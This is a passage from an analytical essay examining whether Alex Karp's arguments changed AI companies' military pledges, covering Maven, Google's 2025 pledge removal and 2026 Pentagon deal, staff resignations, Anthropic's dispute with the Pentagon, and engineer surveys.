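Karp wrote in the Post that Maven could make drones more accurate, which suggests that leaving the project might lead to more deaths. One member of the Maven team made that argument explicitly after an American drone strike killed ten civilians during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul. Maven played no part in the strike. According to Kraus, the team member blamed Google's resistance, writing on LinkedIn that the ten "would have been alive" if the effort to put AI on drone video had not been delayed.

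This holds only if Google's exit delayed Maven enough to keep it off that drone's video, the software would have detected something the crew missed, and the crew would have called off the strike as a result. Kraus reports no evidence for any of these conditions. Software that marks people and vehicles might have revealed bystanders, but it could not have shown whether a driver was a militant.

Another team member, discussing a 2011 friendly-fire incident, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". That claim is hard to reconcile with Maven's early performance, when more than half of its detections were wrong.

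A Google engineer who had opposed the contract was unconvinced: "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Kraus thinks her complaint is easy to answer if taken literally, since AI can quickly spot civilians and warning signs that people miss. But he considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear. Faster targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. Several people with military experience also told Manson they suspected that killing through a screen makes it feel less morally serious.

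Total civilian deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average civilian deaths per strike. If, hypothetically, better detection halved the deaths per strike but faster targeting tripled the number of strikes, total deaths would rise by half. Greater accuracy alone therefore doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. The Pentagon's figures for the Iran war give the pace of strikes but not the civilian deaths per strike, and without both, nobody can say whether Google's refusal led to more deaths or fewer.

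In a 2022 letter published by Palantir, Karp conceded that "lives have been saved and taken" as a result of its software. By November 2026 the company was putting civilian protection at the centre of its pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

### Three companies that refuse

Karp's 2019 argument gives him no grounds to criticize a company that has never sold to the military, takes no other government work and sells nothing to adversaries. Such a company has dropped no contract, and its position is consistent. To criticize it, he would have to rely on its debt to the state, or show that it has a capability nobody else can supply.

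When a company leaves at the end of its contract, as Google did, the government loses a supplier but can still have the work done. The government agreed to the end date, and in Google's case it had nine months' warning. The company may be inconsistent, depending on what else it sells and to whom, but it has not taken a public decision away from officials.

Karp's argument is strongest against a company that breaks a contract midway, when soldiers may already depend on the software and the government has had no time to find a replacement. His January 2020 question about whether soldiers would trust a supplier that drops out fits this case best. Even here, the main wrong is an ordinary broken promise, and Karp would presumably excuse a company that left because the customer was using its product illegally. The Google employees wanted the company to break its contract midway when they called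 on Pichai to cancel Maven at once, so Karp's argument is a stronger objection to their demand than to what Google did.

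## Whether Karp's criticism changed companies' military AI pledges

Karp believes his side has prevailed, and told WIRED in late 2025, "We won that battle." WIRED's *In Alex Karp's World, Palantir Is the Underdog* (2025), a podcast episode about the interview, covers how his ideology "has rippled across Silicon Valley". Companies have moved towards his position. Google dropped its pledge against weapons work in February 2025, and by autumn 2026 most leading American AI companies had agreed to let the Pentagon use their technology for classified work.

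It is harder to establish how much of this Karp caused. He may have led companies to change their pledges, given them arguments for changes they had already decided to make for other reasons, or only predicted changes that were coming anyway. Showing that he caused the changes would require testimony or documents from the people who decided, or at least signs that they were responding to him. Showing that he supplied the arguments would require reasoning in a company's statements that was distinctively his, because executives could have picked up a common argument anywhere. He can be credited with a prediction only if he made it beforehand and it could have turned out wrong.

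There is little sign that Karp made a real prediction. He came closest in January 2019, when he called resistance to defence contracts a "loser position", but that was more a judgement than a forecast, and it was too vague for later events to prove wrong.

### Google drops its pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and some surveillance. It explained the change in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, co-written by Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Google argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and international bodies now published standards companies could follow. It also cited global competition for AI leadership "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". It said that democracies should lead and that companies should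 work with governments that share their values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

Google replaced the ban with a case-by-case judgement. It promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh potential risks". In 2018 it had applied that test to technology likely to cause overall harm, but had ruled out weapons regardless of their benefits.

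Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned over Google's military work, reports in his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis later told staff the principles "haven't changed". Turner replied that a company commits to a principle in advance so that it cannot talk itself out of it later. He is right that the text changed, since Google had removed two explicit prohibitions.

A year after dropping its pledge, Google was still refusing some weapons work and had not accepted Karp's view that technology companies should build what the armed forces ask for. On 11 February 2026 it told the government that it was leaving a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology that turns spoken commands into instructions for autonomous drone swarms. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review,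 according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

### The classified agreement of April 2026

Google was more willing to sell the military its general-purpose models. In January 2026, Hassabis told staff that the company was "leaning more" into defence and national security contracts, according to Claw Times, citing Business Insider. Turner writes that the Pentagon that month gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms.

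Google signed on 27 April. The company told reporters that it had amended an existing contract to give the Pentagon access to its models through a programming interface, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported that the agreement covers "any lawful government purpose". Under the wording it published, the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision.

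This wording probably does not bind the Pentagon, though it looks like a usage restriction. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that "should not be used for" means such a use is unwelcome but not a breach of contract. The agreement also gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. OpenAI said it had kept full control of its safety systems in its February deal, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

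The agreement also makes the drone-swarm decision a weaker guide to Google's future conduct. Google's reviewers knew what the drone contest was for. Turner argues that they cannot weigh benefits against risks when the military may use a model for any lawful purpose and need not tell Google which. He suspects the models run on isolated military servers, where Google could not monitor their use.

### The staff response

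On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees, many of them at DeepMind, sent Pichai a letter urging him to refuse all classified work. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power," they wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They argued that refusing was the only way Google could be sure it would not be associated with harmful uses, because its staff would be unable to see what the military was doing. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May.

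Google had backed down in 2018, but this time it told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. DeepMind's British staff then launched a campaign for what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

Resignations followed over several months. Turner left, and *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that René Mayrhofer, a director of security for the Android operating system, left in June. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, and had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest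 of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, left the same month. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026). Google replied that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI Principles.

Jeff Dean's departure is the most prominent and the hardest to interpret. Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He left in August 2026 to found a company with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner praised him for honouring the pledge but acknowledged that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon deal.

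### Google's reasons and Karp's

Google's 2025 post overlaps clearly with only one of Karp's premises, that rivals will build AI weapons anyway and refusal weakens the West, but Google wrote about competition for leadership in AI generally and did not mention weapons. It did not argue that leaving Maven had taken a decision that belonged to the public, or that it was inconsistent to refuse military work while accepting other government work. Its point about AI becoming a general-purpose technology is not one of Karp's premises.

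The argument about competition was not distinctively Karp's either, so Google could have written the same post if he had never spoken. NonZero Newsletter says the idea that America must lead the democracies against authoritarian powers has become more popular among elites in recent years, and calls Karp perhaps its most intense representative among military contractors. In October 2018, three months before Karp's remarks at Davos, Jeff Bezos defended Amazon's work for the Pentagon.

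In the post, Google kept the right to judge each project and did not adopt Karp's premise that officials, not executives, should decide. Google in effect accepted that premise in the 2026 agreement, when it gave up any veto over lawful government decisions. But the Pentagon was demanding similar terms from all its AI suppliers, so the clause is better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted than of a change in Google's views.

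Karp might have influenced Google indirectly by making Pentagon officials wary of it. In March 2026 the New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018. Karp had asked in 2020 whether soldiers would trust a supplier that does this. But the Pentagon already knew what had happened, because it had dealt with Google directly over Maven. The newspaper reported that officials were also reluctant because Dean and other Google researchers had just signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic.

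### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic is harder for Karp to criticise than Google, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the military. In 2024 it partnered with Palantir to offer its Claude models to the Pentagon, which came to use them mainly through Palantir. Anthropic insisted that the models not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes".

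The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about how their dispute began. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, alleged that Palantir had told the department that Anthropic was asking whether the military had used its models to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Mathews (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* that Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with Palantir beyond routine technical matters. In late February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to drop its restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could not "in good conscience" agree, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

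Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California called the designation "Orwellian" and blocked its enforcement. But the Pentagon had also made the designation under a second law, and by September the federal appeals court in Washington hearing that case had not suspended it.

Karp largely took the Pentagon's side. In March he told Mathews that the department should have "wide license" to use AI products against foreign enemies. He would have favoured "very heavy" legal constraints if China, Russia and Iran were not going to build the same things, but he was sure they would. He also said the Pentagon had no plans to use the products domestically, and that he was "totally in favor" of limits on domestic agencies. He suggested that technology companies should form a consortium and impose those limits themselves.

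On domestic surveillance, Karp and Anthropic wanted much the same result. If the Pentagon had no plans for such surveillance, Anthropic's restriction would have affected it little, though officials could still object to a supplier setting the terms. Requiring that AI uses be lawful would not rule out surveillance, since legal experts told Nolan that the government can legally buy Americans' data from brokers and analyse it with AI. Karp's proposed consortium is also hard to reconcile with his premise that elected officials should decide contested questions, because its members would be executives setting rules for government agencies.

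His argument about soldiers abandoned by their supplier does not fit Anthropic well either, because the Pentagon ended the relationship. Karp can still rely on the premise that officials should decide. On that view, a usage restriction is a partial refusal, and it matters most when the military already depends on the product. The military did depend on Claude. Gioino reported in early March that the Pentagon had confirmed Claude was key to preparations for the strike on Iran.

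Palantir also had a commercial reason to want Anthropic to give way. Gioino pointed out that losing Claude would force Palantir to rebuild its products around other models in the middle of its contracts, somewhat damaging its reputation for reliability. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp told Mathews, referring to large language models.

In a July interview, Karp attacked both Anthropic and OpenAI and called the AI industry "effing insane", according to Moore (2026), *‘Something has gone completely wrong’*. OpenAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, so his main complaint against it probably wasn't that it refused military work.

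Replacing Claude was manageable. Michael said in September that all of Palantir's Maven work had moved to other models months earlier, as had about 90% of the military's classified use overall (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called the earlier reliance on one model a mistake. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had had no operational impact. Both men have reason to play down the disruption, and neither gave performance figures. Still, the Pentagon kept its system running, and Anthropic did not get to decide how the military uses AI.

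Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar named Google, OpenAI and xAI among the companies whose models the Pentagon now uses. Google's AI may therefore be back in the programme Google left in 2019, this time inside Palantir's platform, although sharing a customer does not make the two companies partners. Sankar also said that Palantir's commercial business was growing because customers could switch models. Palantir therefore gains when more AI companies agree to military work, even if some of them compete with it.

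Anthropic kept its restrictions throughout. The threat of losing its military business did not move the company, so Karp's criticism was unlikely to. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline, after publicly supporting the same limits. The timing suggests that the Pentagon's ultimatum led to the deal, rather than Karp's arguments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic".

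### What engineers thought about defence work

Karp and Zamiska accuse Silicon Valley's engineers of indifference to their country. Two surveys from the years after Maven suggest that most engineers were not hostile to the military, so companies may have been able to change their pledges without anyone first changing the engineers' minds.

*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of AI professionals for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers contacted several thousand people, and about 160 at American AI companies responded, so the respondents may not be typical. FedScoop reported that 38% were positive about working with the military, 39% neutral and 24% negative. According to CSET, 7% were extremely negative about working on the Pentagon's AI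 projects.

The RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the US government, published a larger survey in 2022. Between December 2020 and April 2021 it questioned 1,178 software engineers from Silicon Valley, traditional defence contractors and university computer science programmes. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reported that at least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. But more than three-quarters of each group saw Russia and China as serious threats, and nearly 90% of participants thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* later compared the two surveys and concluded that most technology professionals were willing to work on Pentagon projects.

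One RAND result supports Karp's complaint that engineers do not share the burden of defence. Fewer than 2% of the Silicon Valley respondents had served in the armed forces, compared with almost 20% of those at defence contractors. Respondents in both surveys mostly accepted military work, but a substantial minority objected to helping kill people. The Maven protest fits that pattern. Both surveys predate the full-scale war in Ukraine and the current generation of AI, so they cannot show what engineers think now.

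### Other explanations

The war in Ukraine probably made military work more respectable, and it gave Maven its breakthrough. Google won a place on the Pentagon's cloud contract in the war's first year. But the company kept its weapons pledge for three years after the invasion and did not mention Ukraine when it dropped the pledge, so the war can only be part of the explanation.

Competition with China is a better-supported explanation, because Google cited global competition as a reason, although it did not name China. But a company may give the public its more presentable reasons, and the obvious alternative explanation is money. Once Google had general-purpose models, it could sell them to the military without building anything specially for it, so refusing meant giving up revenue from an existing product. The value of the April agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much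 revenue influenced Google's decision.

Employees also had less power than in 2018. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven (not the Fortune reporter of the same name), blamed layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry. She said that after Maven Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. This helps explain why Google could ignore its staff in 2026, but not why it wanted the contract.

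Government pressure best explains the timing of the 2026 agreements. Google signed within the Pentagon's 180-day period, two months after it saw the government put pressure on Anthropic. By October, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and others had signed similar agreements, according to 王. The pressure on Anthropic cannot explain why Google had removed its pledge a year earlier, though Google did so two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office.

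No executive at Google or any other company has publicly credited Karp with changing a pledge, and these other causes would probably have been enough without him. Palantir's success may have been more persuasive than his arguments. Its revenue reached roughly $4 billion in 2025 and its share price more than doubled that year, according to *Is Alex Karp for real?* (Albergotti, 2025). Other executives could see that a software company might prosper from military work despite protests. This explanation is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it either.

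Karp's claim that "we won that battle" fairly describes where most of the industry now stands on selling AI to the military, but there is little evidence that his own influence brought this about. The claim was also premature, since in the year after he made it, Google left the drone-swarm contest and Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business rather than drop its restrictions.
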